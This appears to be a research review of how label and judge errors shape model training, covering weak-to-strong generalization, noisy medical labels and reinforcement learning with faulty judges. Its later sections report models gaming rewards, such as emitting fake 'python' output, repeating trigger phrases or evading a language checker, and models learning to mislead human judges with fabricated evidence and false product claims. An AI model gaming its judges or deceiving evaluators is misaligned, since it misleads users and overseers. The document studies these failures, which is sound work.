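In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) studied a relatively hard task, checking AI answers against long documents. Labeling errors that depended on the item significantly harmed the models they trained to do this, whereas random errors did not have the same effect.

### When random errors do more damage

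Medical images provide an exception. In *From Theory to Decision Rule*, Xu, James and Ryu (2026) had BiomedCLIP, an AI model for biomedical images, label three image collections. They trained some student models on these labels plus a small number of gold labels, and others on gold labels they had corrupted at random, at the same nominal error rate. The table shows the students' AUC, the chance that a model ranks an image with a condition above one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The ranges cover different numbers of gold labels.

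| Images | Error rate | BiomedCLIP's errors | Random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph-node tissue | 27.2% | 0.84–0.85 | 0.94–0.96 |
| Skin lesions | 20.5% | 0.59–0.74 | 0.78–0.81 |
| Chest X-rays | 28.3% | 0.62–0.63 | 0.58–0.60 |

The lymph-node result is the clearest. Each image had one label, cancer or no cancer. BiomedCLIP's AUC was about 0.84, and students trained on its labels did about as well. A student trained on 5,000 gold labels alone reached an AUC of 0.97, but adding 50,000 of BiomedCLIP's labels lowered that to 0.87.

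On skin lesions, part of the gap probably comes from missing information. BiomedCLIP classified lesions only as malignant or not, while the student models had to distinguish eight diagnoses. The randomly corrupted labels still gave the right diagnosis most of the time.

The result reversed on chest X-rays because each image had fifteen separate labels, most of them for rare findings. If a finding is present in 2% of 5,000 images, 100 images have it and 4,900 don't. Flipping 28.3% of the labels at random leaves about 72 correct positive labels and creates about 1,387 false ones. About 95% of the positive labels the student learns from are then wrong.

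BiomedCLIP's errors were of a different kind, because it scored only whether an X-ray looked abnormal, and the researchers applied that score to every finding. The score is a crude label for fluid in the lungs, but it carried some information because X-rays showing fluid usually look abnormal. With 100 gold labels, students trained on BiomedCLIP's labels reached an AUC of 0.80 for this finding, compared with 0.59 for students trained on random errors. The label did badly on the category "no finding", with an AUC of only 0.28, presumably because a high score for abnormality is evidence against that category.

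The random errors on X-rays would still average out with enough images, because a positive label would appear on about 72% of images with a finding and 28% of those without it. The reversal shows that this can take a very large number of images when the finding is rare. That could matter for hard tasks, since a subtle flaw in a proof or a hidden security hole may also be rare. The error rates also weren't perfectly matched, because Xu and colleagues applied a rate of 28.3% to all fifteen labels, when it measured how often BiomedCLIP's single normal-or-abnormal classification was wrong.

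### Why students inherit some errors and not others

Several mathematical studies explain these results, mostly for students that learn simple combinations of fixed features. Li and Cai give an exact account for one such case. Suppose the labels are scores for essays, and the student can use an essay's length and vocabulary but has no information about the labeler's mood. Then:

1. The part of the labeler's error that depends on length is something the student can express. Training copies it in full, because copying it improves the fit to the labels just as learning the truth does.
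2. The part that depends on mood is something the student can't express, so training filters it out.
3. The student also misses any part of the truth that it can't express, such as whether the essay's argument is sound.

The student's average squared error is the error from step 1 plus the missing truth from step 3. Suppose the labels have an average squared error of 5, of which 4 comes from length and 1 from mood, and the missing truth adds 2. The student's error is 4 + 2 = 6, which is worse than the labels. If 4 came from mood and 1 from length, the labels would be just as inaccurate, but the student's error would be 1 + 2 = 3. Li and Cai construct a pair of cases with these totals. Their earlier example with two possible truths shows that a developer can't tell from unlabeled data which case applies.

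*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) applies a similar idea to larger networks by comparing the main patterns that the student and its supervisor have learned to recognize. The errors that limit the student involve patterns that it recognizes and the supervisor doesn't. A measure of this mismatch, which needs no correct labels, predicted how well weak-to-strong training worked in experiments with 52 language models. The paper also shows that a student can memorize wrong labels in its training data and still answer new questions correctly, as long as the errors don't line up with patterns it uses to generalize.

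Capability limits can also hurt a student by making labels uninformative. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds that when a supervisor cannot represent part of the truth, its student learns to discard that part, even if the student could have learned it. For example, if no labeler can follow the twelfth step of a proof, their labels won't depend on whether that step is valid, so a student that can follow the step will learn to ignore its validity.

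Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't solve this. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, in its setting, a model trained on biased labels doesn't converge on the truth.

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) shows that, under strict conditions, the student's squared error is lower than its supervisor's by at least the amount by which the two still disagree after training. If the labels have an error of 5, and the student still differs from them by 4 after fitting them as closely as it can, its own error is at most 1. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to sorting items into categories, although its method measures the mismatch with the labels in the opposite direction from standard training.

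These proofs assume that the student can express the truth exactly, and that it disagrees with the labels only because it can't fit them any better. They don't guarantee anything about a student that disagrees because its training went wrong. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that a student's improvement also has an upper limit, which is a constant times the square root of its disagreement with the supervisor. Training on the supervisor's labels reduces that disagreement, so the more closely the student fits the labels, the lower the limit on its improvement.

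### Do strong students outgrow their supervisors' errors?

Burns and colleagues found that larger student models copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to learn those errors and their training rewarded copying them. If that trend continued, a very capable model might learn the intended task from human labels without copying most of the mistakes.

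Some later work supports this. EleutherAI, a research group that studies open models, had a model with 0.5 billion parameters supervise one with 8 billion. The student outperformed its supervisor on all 21 datasets where there was room to improve. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows that in one simple kind of network, the student's error can shrink as the square of the supervisor's, so cutting the supervisor's error to a tenth would cut the student's to a hundredth. The student may not need to be the more capable model. In *Can Active Label Correction Improve LLM-based Modular AI Systems?* (2024), a model trained on GPT-3.5's labels was right 84.0% of the time, compared with 75.6% for GPT-3.5. However, GPT-3.5's errors did more harm than any of the simulated errors in the study.

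But larger students don't always do better. On chess puzzles, PGR fell as students grew. In the lymph-node study, Xu and colleagues tried six students, the largest with eleven times as many parameters as the smallest, and all six had an AUC between 0.84 and 0.87. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik, 2026) used four collections of texts to compare students with the AI models that had labeled their training data. The students scored within about 3 points of their labelers on all four collections, and slightly below them on three. Students trained on correct labels scored 6 to 16 points above the labelers. The students in this study were much smaller than the labelers, so the results don't show what a superhuman student would do.

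A more basic problem, which Burns and colleagues raise themselves, is that a capable model may find human errors easier to predict than a small model's errors. Their student models had learned from text written by people, which gave them little basis for predicting how a weak language model would go wrong. The same text is full of human mistakes and other people's reactions to them. A model trained on it may be able to predict very well which flawed arguments people find convincing, so it might learn "what a labeler would approve" as easily as "what is correct". The experiment that included the supervisor's verdict in the question is an extreme version of this.

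The students may also have had an unfair advantage. Their training text included examples of people doing the test tasks well, so they had already seen something like the right answers. On a task that no person can do, a model would have no such examples.

EleutherAI suggests that the labels are better evidence for the supervisor's habits than for the truth, because the habits fit the labels better. But the student starts with a stronger inclination toward the truth, so it learns the truth first, and further training gradually outweighs that inclination. Burns and colleagues saw this on the chatbot preference task, where students with much weaker supervisors often improved and then got worse before finishing one pass through the data. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) reports the same sequence in a mathematical analysis of a simple network.

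Stopping training at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points on language tasks, but the researchers could find that moment only by checking against correct answers. The confidence loss is an alternative that doesn't need correct answers. It worked well for the largest gaps between student and supervisor, but EleutherAI, testing smaller models, found only weak evidence that it helped. It did better than ordinary training on 16 of 21 datasets, which could be due to chance.

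It is therefore still uncertain whether capable students will copy human errors. Burns and colleagues tested students from 2023 or earlier. Current models know more about most tasks, which should help them answer correctly despite bad labels, but they probably also know more about how people judge, which could help them copy human errors.

### Using the comparison as a test

The experiments with matched error rates suggest a way for developers to test their own labels:

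1. Obtain gold labels for a set of training items, and count how often the ordinary labels are wrong.
2. Make a second set of labels by corrupting the gold labels at random until they are wrong equally often.
3. Train the same model separately on the ordinary labels, the randomly corrupted labels and the gold labels.
4. Compare all three on other items with gold labels.

In NoiseBench, nearly all the damage from the experts' labels came from errors that the model could learn. For the crowd workers' labels, simulated errors did almost as much damage as the real ones.

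The simulated errors that were compared with the crowd workers' errors weren't completely random. About 62% of the crowd workers' errors were missed names, and the simulation removed names at the same rate. A model trained on either set would learn to mark too few names, which is a systematic error. The comparison therefore shows only the extra damage from *which* names the crowd workers missed. Adding a comparison with errors spread evenly over all possible labels would show the rest of the damage. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that models handled those errors more easily.

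Small differences in results should be checked with repeated runs. In Khan and Misri's study, two runs on the same 564 examples differed by 2.3 percentage points only because of random choices made during training. Results for rare categories should also be reported separately, since the X-ray study shows that random errors can overwhelm these categories and make the real labels look better than they are.

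The test shows whether a model can learn the errors, but not why labelers made them. Finding the cause requires an experiment that gives the labelers more time, clearer instructions or help.

It also requires enough gold labels to train a model, which can be too expensive on hard tasks. A cheaper version trains the model on the ordinary labels and uses gold labels only for testing, to see how often the model repeats the labelers' errors. With two possible labels, a model that is right on 90% of test items should repeat only about 10% of the labelers' errors if its own errors are unrelated to theirs. If it repeats 60%, it has probably learned to make the same mistakes. Some of the overlap could come from items that are hard for everyone, so it helps to compare the result with that of a model that never saw these labels.

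## What happens when a model is rewarded by a judge that errs?

Reinforcement learning differs from training on a fixed set of labels because the model writes the answers that the judge sees. A judge is anything that accepts or rejects answers, such as a person, an AI model or a set of software tests. A model that learns from fixed labels may copy their errors, but it can't add new errors to the labels. In reinforcement learning, the model's answers shift toward whatever the judge accepts, so the judge's error rate can change during training even if the judge stays the same.

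Suppose a judge accepts every right answer, but also accepts any wrong answer that cites a source. At first only 5% of the model's wrong answers cite one, so the false-positive rate is 5%. Each time one of these answers is rewarded, the model becomes slightly more likely to cite a source. If 90% of its wrong answers eventually cite one, the false-positive rate rises to 90%, even though the judge's standard hasn't changed. Someone who tested the judge only before training would have measured 5% and missed the increase.

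### Random errors mostly slow learning

When a judge can mark answers right or wrong, developers often train with an algorithm called group relative policy optimization, which repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem.
2. The judge gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and usually divides the result by the standard deviation.
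4. It adjusts the model so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

If every answer in the group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that problem.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random errors do to this process. An error is random here if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right. A right answer then earns an average reward of 1 − FN, where FN is the false-negative rate, and a wrong answer earns FP, the false-positive rate. The difference is

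*J* = 1 − FP − FN

Let *g* be the share of right answers in the group. The average reward is *g*(1 − FN) + (1 − *g*)FP. Subtracting it leaves (1 − *g*)*J* for a right answer and −*gJ* for a wrong one. A perfect judge has a *J* of 1, so random errors multiply the learning signal by *J*. (Dividing by the standard deviation adds a further factor.)

For example, suppose 40% of the answers are right, FP is 20% and FN is 30%, so *J* is 0.5. Right answers get 0.3 more reward than average and wrong ones get 0.2 less, compared with 0.6 and 0.4 under a perfect judge. The signal is half as strong, and Rad and colleagues estimate training would need roughly twice as many steps.

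In their analysis, right answers eventually take over whenever *J* is above 0, however noisy the judge. At 0 the model drifts, and below 0 wrong answers take over. If a judge has the same accuracy *p* on right and wrong answers, *J* equals 2*p* − 1, so right answers take over when *p* is above one half. Condorcet's theorem has the same threshold, and noise averages out over thousands of rewards much as it does over thousands of votes.

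Rad and colleagues tested this by adding random errors to the rewards of a model learning to write Python programs. Accuracy rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative, but even when it rose, it didn't reach the level achieved with correct rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of errors by automated judges, lists the scores. The model scored 20.8 with correct rewards. With a *J* of 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

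The formulas in *Rate or Fate?* may partly explain the gap. Late in training, taking ten times as many steps cuts errors by a factor of 100 if the judge never rejects a right answer, but only by a factor of 10 if it sometimes does. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore stop well short of the accuracy that the theory predicts.

The analysis also treats each problem separately, so a positive average *J* can occur even when training makes answers worse on some problems. In World 2, the earlier example, labelers are right 90% of the time on four-fifths of items but only 10% of the time on the remaining fifth, the blind spot. *J* is 0.8 on the ordinary items and −0.8 in the blind spot, where rewards favor wrong answers and more training makes them more common. This happens even though the average *J* is 0.48, which suggests slow but successful learning. Real models apply what they learn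 on one problem to others, so training on ordinary items might reduce this effect.

### Errors the model can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random judging errors with systematic ones. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because a computer can check every answer and count the judge's errors throughout training. Training ran for up to 500 steps, and at each step the model gave four answers to each of 64 problems. The researchers started with a perfect judge and added one kind of error at a time. The table shows the models' accuracy on 500 new problems.

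| Errors added to the judge | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 21% | 16% |
| None | 86% | 94% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82% | 87% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84% | 80% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85% | 93% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69% | 54% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64% | 54% |
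| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 1% | 2% |

Egashira and colleagues sort the results into delay, plateau and collapse. Random errors mostly delayed learning, although OLMo was still 14 points behind when the judge rejected half of its right answers. A judge that rejected a common format also caused only a delay.

When the judge accepted near misses, the false-positive rate was close to 100% by about step 50. Nearly every answer then earned the same reward, so the algorithm had almost no differences in reward to learn from, and the models' accuracy stopped improving.

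The two trigger words led to different results because they encouraged different habits. With "Certainly", the models learned to open with that word and then mostly solved the problem properly, so accuracy plateaued. With "python", they learned to write something that looked like a program and its output, with a made-up number as the result. This earned more reward than real arithmetic, and accuracy collapsed.

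The pattern held when Egashira and colleagues repeated the main runs with different random seeds and when they used a 32-billion-parameter model. But the same faulty judge can affect models differently. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so it never received the reward for doing so, and it learned normally. The same model collapsed under most versions of the judge that accepted near misses, perhaps because it could already produce near misses easily.

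### Why false negatives usually do less harm

A model can often learn to avoid false negatives. If a judge rejects right answers in one format but rewards them in others, the model switches formats and the false-negative rate falls. Egashira and colleagues tested an extreme case in which the judge rejected every answer in English, which at first was almost every answer. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to write answers that the language-identification program misclassified. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

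Systematic false positives tend to reinforce themselves. The judge rewards a type of wrong answer, the model produces more of it, and the judge then has more chances to reward it.

False negatives do more lasting damage when the judge rejects every version of the right answer. If a judge rejects everything on some topic, the model gets no training signal on that topic. On a hard task, a labeler who rejects every proof they can't follow might push a model toward simpler proofs, but would teach it nothing about theorems that have only complicated proofs.

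False positives also make up a larger share of the rewards on hard tasks. Suppose only 2% of a model's answers are right, and a judge accepts all of those and 10% of the wrong ones. In every hundred answers, it accepts 2 right ones and about 10 wrong ones, so 83% of the rewards go to wrong answers. If the false positives are random, the model can still learn, because a right answer gets ten times the reward that a wrong one gets on average. If the false positives all share a property that the model can reproduce, that property is the easiest thing for it to learn.

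### Why a low error rate at the start can be misleading

To find out which triggers do the most damage, Egashira and colleagues repeated the OLMo experiment with 51 three-word phrases. The judge accepted any answer containing the chosen phrase. They recorded how common the phrase was at the start, and whether answers containing it were right more or less often than others. Four of the phrases show the pattern:

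| Rewarded phrase | Share of answers at the start | How often answers with it were right | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "add the first" | 5.1% | More than average | 72% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | More than average | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | Less than average | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | Less than average | 2% |

Phrases that went with right answers became more common because the model was learning to give right answers anyway. Accuracy then plateaued, since the model earned the reward whether or not it finished the problem correctly. A rare phrase that went with wrong answers tended to disappear before the model could exploit it, but if such a phrase was common, the model used it more and more. When the phrase was "reason step by", the model ended up repeating the instructions instead of answering.

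The value of *J* at the start would not have predicted this. In the "reason step by" run, accuracy fell to 2% even though *J* started at about 0.87, assuming that about 12.8% of wrong answers contained the phrase and that the judge accepted all right answers. Randomly accepting half of wrong answers gives a *J* of only 0.5, yet OLMo still reached 87% accuracy. Each phrase had only one run, and some runs stopped early, so the exact scores are less reliable than the overall pattern.

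Removing some of a judge's errors can even make the trained model less accurate. Egashira and colleagues changed the judge that accepted near misses on both sides of the true value so that it accepted them on only one side. This lowered the initial false-positive rate, but the trained models ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. If the true value is 100 and the judge accepts anything from 90 to 110, the model's safest answer is 100. If the judge accepts only 100 to 110, the safest answer is 105, which is wrong.

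A judge's error can do less harm when it is inconsistent. When "python" earned a reward only 80% of the time, learning was much slower but accuracy no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the models learned almost normally. This suggests that polling several judges with the same weakness could be risky, because voting would make the error more consistent. If each of five judges independently rewards "python" 80% of the time, their majority vote rewards it 94% of the time.

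### Do these results hold outside arithmetic?

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that the structure of an error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning, but performance plateaus or collapses when the model can learn to trigger false positives. They also report that models have learned to exploit real automated judges, sometimes until the models' true performance collapsed.

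This distinction explains why two studies seem to disagree about how much noise training can tolerate. Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards on a random 40% of mathematics questions, which gives a *J* of 0.2. Their model still reached 72.0% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% without errors. At 50%, where *J* is 0, it learned nothing. Zhu and Kang (2026) concluded that noisy data is destructive, but their errors weren't random. They replaced correct answers in the key with mistakes the model itself had made, and a model can easily learn a mistake it already tends to make. This lowered performance by 1.5 percentage points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

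Random errors can also do harm. A Llama model collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of the rewards, although *J* was 0.4. El Mansouri and colleagues found that random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. They trained for a fixed time and penalized the model for moving too far from its starting point, which can prevent it from ever catching up with a model trained without the errors.

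The review also describes judges with accuracies of up to 81% that made a model worse than it was before training. If their errors had been random and equally common on right and wrong answers, 81% accuracy would mean a *J* of 0.62, and the model should have improved. Judges with at least 92% accuracy improved it. Accuracy is therefore a rough guide to whether training will help, but the accuracy needed can be far above 50%.

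Some systematic errors do little harm because the model can't turn them into a general strategy. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small model on 250 Python exercises using either of two sets of tests. The original tests, about three per exercise, let many wrong programs pass. The stricter set had about 105 per exercise. The weak tests inflated the model's training score by 8.37 points. On new exercises, however, the model scored only 0.20 points lower than one trained with the strict tests, and a drop of more than 0.75 points was unlikely.

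The weak tests accept the same wrong program every time, so repeating them wouldn't remove this error. But a wrong program that passes the tests for one exercise doesn't help the model with the next. Untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs, and the rate of false positives didn't grow during training. Zhang used models with at most 1.5 billion parameters and 400 training steps in the main experiment, so a larger model might still find a pattern in the tests' weaknesses.

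Gupta and Joshi's explanation is easier to apply after training than before. They call a false positive exploitable if the model can produce what triggers it often enough for training to reinforce that behavior, but developers may not find this out until training goes wrong. The review also took its distinction between random and systematic errors from Egashira and colleagues, so it extends their account to other studies rather than reaching it independently.

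A judge can also be less accurate when it grades better models. In one comparison that the review describes, an AI judge without an answer key caught 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% from stronger ones. It rejected 49.0% of right answers on hard problems and 0.6% on the easiest quarter. These figures come from comparing different models, so they don't show that a judge becomes less accurate as a model improves within one training run.

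A model can improve during training even when the judge rewarding it doesn't work. Shao and colleagues gave a Qwen mathematics model random rewards, which have a *J* of 0, and its score on a standard test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. With random rewards, other families of models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but the Qwen model had probably already seen much of the test. When given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model.

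This matters for the whole field because 44 of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. Most were about mathematics, and few used a model with more than 32 billion parameters. The distinction between harmless and harmful errors fits the evidence well, but researchers have hardly tested it on the long, open-ended tasks where judges struggle most.

### Human judges with a few minutes per answer

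In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model is the judge during training, so the language model can exploit its mistakes. People would notice afterward if only the reward model makes those mistakes, but mistakes that people share are more dangerous because people then approve the results too.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens. On a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it against two reward models, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot responses. On a programming task, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

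Next, 35 people had three minutes to judge each reading answer, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The judges didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in how often people approved answers | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
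| False positives before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| False positives after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, but people approved their answers more often. The false positive rate rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading task with the task-specific reward model, and by 18.3 points on programming. Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase isn't due to a change in which questions it missed.

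In each of the three experiments, at least 71% of the judges made more errors after the model was trained. Carelessness doesn't explain the increase. The judges earned more for correct judgments, and on the reading task they used the full three minutes both before and after training. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's answers and ran slightly more tests. The trained reading model gave more consistent arguments and more convincing made-up evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the judges' own tests.

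An increase like this can change whether extra judges help. Suppose every wrong answer on the reading task were equally convincing and people judged independently. Before training with the task-specific reward model, a majority vote of five people would have reduced false positives from 41% to 33%. After training, the same vote would have increased them from 65% to 77%.

### Problems in the training setup

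Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that bugs in the training may have caused much of the effect. In the code, they found two major problems with the reading task. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the training code cut them off after fewer than 500. They had GPT-4o compare the shortened stories with the originals, and it judged that the shortened versions lacked enough information to answer 86% to 88% of the questions.

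The reward models received only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument. Without the story, they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. The model was unlikely to find the right answer, and finding it would have earned little extra reward. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

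The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the token limit may have encouraged dense code, which is harder for people to read.

They then corrected the reading experiment that used the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original result therefore seems to depend on several details of the setup.

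The original study's first author told the critics that withholding the story from the reward model was deliberate, because human judges in earlier research hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help in checking the arguments, and that the original paper doesn't mention the restriction. The paper describes the training as a standard setup, so readers had no reason to expect the restriction.

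In their critique, Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the human study. Their corrected model still gave wrong answers 28% of the time, and nobody has measured whether people found those answers more convincing than before. A model can become more accurate overall while its wrong answers become more persuasive. The critics accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that the original experiments show how strong the effect is in normal training.

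Wen and colleagues' measurements still show that people approved more wrong answers from these particular models, but they are weak evidence that ordinary training on human feedback has this effect. The faulty setup does resemble one kind of hard task, where the model can't find the right answer and the judge can't check it. Rewards then carry almost no information about correctness but can still favor a persuasive style. The experiment can't show how often real tasks are like this.

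### The remaining evidence from people

Other studies show that training can make answers harder for people to judge, but in most of them the researchers intended this. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), researchers at OpenAI trained one model to write correct solutions to school mathematics problems that a small AI judge would accept, and another to write wrong solutions that would fool it. As training went on, people with limited time became more accurate at checking the correct solutions and less accurate at checking the deceptive ones. Although no person took part in the training, what the deceptive model learned about fooling the AI judge also worked on people.

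*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 people and 19 models. Additional training made the models up to 51% more persuasive on political issues, but the methods that increased persuasion also made their claims less accurate. The experiments provide strong evidence about people's beliefs, but the researchers were trying to make the models persuasive, and participants weren't marking answers right or wrong.

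Ordinary customer ratings can create a similar incentive. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on ratings given right after a conversation, before customers knew whether the purchase was suitable. Ratings rose during training, but customers ended up worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. One assistant falsely claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the customer wanted. The problem went away when customers gave their ratings after seeing a simulated outcome. An AI model played the customers during training, but people also got better results from the assistants trained on the later ratings and were more satisfied with them.

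According to the theory in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), training makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false beliefs if agreeable answers are overrepresented among the starting model's high-reward answers. Even if labelers only modestly prefer agreeable answers, those answers can get higher rewards on average, and further training then makes them more common.

Developers may not notice such a weakness in their usual checks. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) corrupted some of the preference labels used to train reward models. Corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels halved the reward signal, which is roughly what the formula for *J* predicts, since randomly reversing a quarter of the labels gives a *J* of 0.5. But the reward models' accuracy at choosing between two answers, the standard test, hardly changed. In a separate experiment, Wu secretly swapped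 people's choices between two texts, and the participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps.

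## How should supervision change once the cause is known?

A developer who knows why labelers make errors can match the remedy to the cause.

| Cause | Typical evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Slips | Labelers change their own answers, at similar rates on all items | Collect more labels per item and take a vote |
| Missing knowledge, skill or time | Accuracy rises when labelers get more time, evidence or training | Hire better-informed judges or give labelers assistance |
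| Blind spot | The majority contradicts gold labels on one kind of item | Buy gold labels for those items, or ask a question people can answer |
| Legitimate disagreement | People stand by different answers and give sound reasons | Record the spread of answers, or state which standard applies |

Asking a different question often means replacing a judgment with a test. Labelers who can't tell whether a program is secure may be able to tell whether a particular attack on it worked.

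When several answers are defensible, *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) uses the distribution of human labels as its target instead of a single true label. A model trained this way would learn, for example, that people split 60 to 40 on an item. Having experts discuss such items may not lead them to agree, since discussion didn't raise overall agreement in TASTE.

Adjusting the Bradley–Terry formula for what each labeler knows can help when better judges are scarce. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* reports that this produced reward models that gave more weight to factual accuracy.

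Correcting for the wrong cause can make labels worse. AI judges often favor longer answers, so a developer might try to subtract the effect of length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested this on summaries of 20 articles, where people also gave longer summaries higher scores. The correction removed useful information, and the judge's success at finding the best summaries fell from 0.52 to 0.43. It helped only on data where length was unrelated to quality.

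### More votes or fewer expert checks?

Suppose one labeler has marked each of 1,000 answers right or wrong, 80% of the labels are correct, and the developer has £560 to improve them. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), labels from three crowd workers cost about £0.41 per text, or roughly £0.14 a label. At that price, £560 buys four more labels for every answer. If an expert check costs forty times as much, the same money buys 100 checks.

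The table shows how many of the 1,000 labels would then be correct, assuming experts are always right. In the middle column, labelers have an 80% chance of judging any answer correctly. In the right-hand column, their chance is 95% on 800 answers and 20% on the other 200, which form a blind spot.

| | Same accuracy on every answer | Blind spot on a fifth of answers |
|---|---|---|
| No further spending | 800 | 800 |
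| Four more labels per answer | 942 | 811 |
| 100 expert checks at random | 820 | 820 |
| 20 random checks, then 80 in the blind spot | (no blind spot) | 868 |

The 4,000 extra labels correct 142 errors in the middle column but only 11 in the right-hand column. The last row assumes that the first 20 checks reveal what the mislabeled answers have in common.

A pilot can help the developer tell whether the labelers have a blind spot. If 50 answers each get five labels and an expert check, the majority label should be wrong on about 3 answers without a blind spot and about 9 with one. The pilot costs £308, which is too much for a £560 budget, but for 100,000 answers it would cost less than 1% of the price of adding four labels to each.

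Expert checks of long technical answers cost far more than labels from a model. At $150 an hour, a two-hour check costs $300, about as much as 800 labels from a leading commercial model at the sentiment study's estimate of $0.36 per text.

Even when extra votes help, each adds less than the one before. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) used three collections of dialogue labeled for emotion to measure how well a few people's labels predicted those of the rest of the panel. The second additional label improved predictions only about a third as much as the first. In all 15 comparisons with a fixed budget, spreading labels over more items did better than concentrating them on fewer, although the paper doesn't present this as a universal rule.

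The best mix of weak and correct labels for training also depends on the budget. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, trained a student model first on weak labels from a small model and then on correct ones. They set the price of a correct label at $1 and a weak one at $0.10. With $65, buying only weak labels was best and gave 70% accuracy. With $257, the best mix was 90% weak labels, which gave 77%. With $4,097, buying only correct labels was best and gave 87%. Larger students needed fewer correct labels. The weak labels taught the student something useful because they were better than chance on average, which labels from a blind spot would not be.

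### Correcting a test instead of every label

A developer who only wants to know a model's average score doesn't need to correct every label. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, collect a cheap label for every answer and an expert label for a random fraction *p*. They use the differences between the two to correct the average. The best fraction is

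*p* = √(*k* × *E* / (*V* − *E*))

Here *k* is the price of a cheap label divided by the price of an expert one, *E* is the average squared difference between them, and *V* is the variance of the expert labels. Suppose *k* is 1/40 and experts would accept half of the answers, so *V* is 0.25. Experts should then check about 13% of answers if cheap labels are wrong 10% of the time, and about 32% if they are wrong 20% of the time. If cheap labels are wrong 25% of the time, this method spends the whole budget on experts.

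The corrected average is unbiased whether the cheap labels' errors are random or systematic, because experts check a random sample. But errors in the unchecked labels remain, so this correction is more useful for testing than for training.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also show how to save money by sending experts more of the answers that the cheap labeler is likely to get wrong. But if cheap labels look reliable in a blind spot, few answers from it reach an expert, and the estimate becomes less precise.

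Random checks can also be inefficient for comparing groups. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) gives the example of comparing how often patients over and under 40 have enlarged hearts. Cheap labels for chest X-rays can be accurate overall but distort the comparison if their error rate depends on age, so it matters which X-rays the radiologists read.

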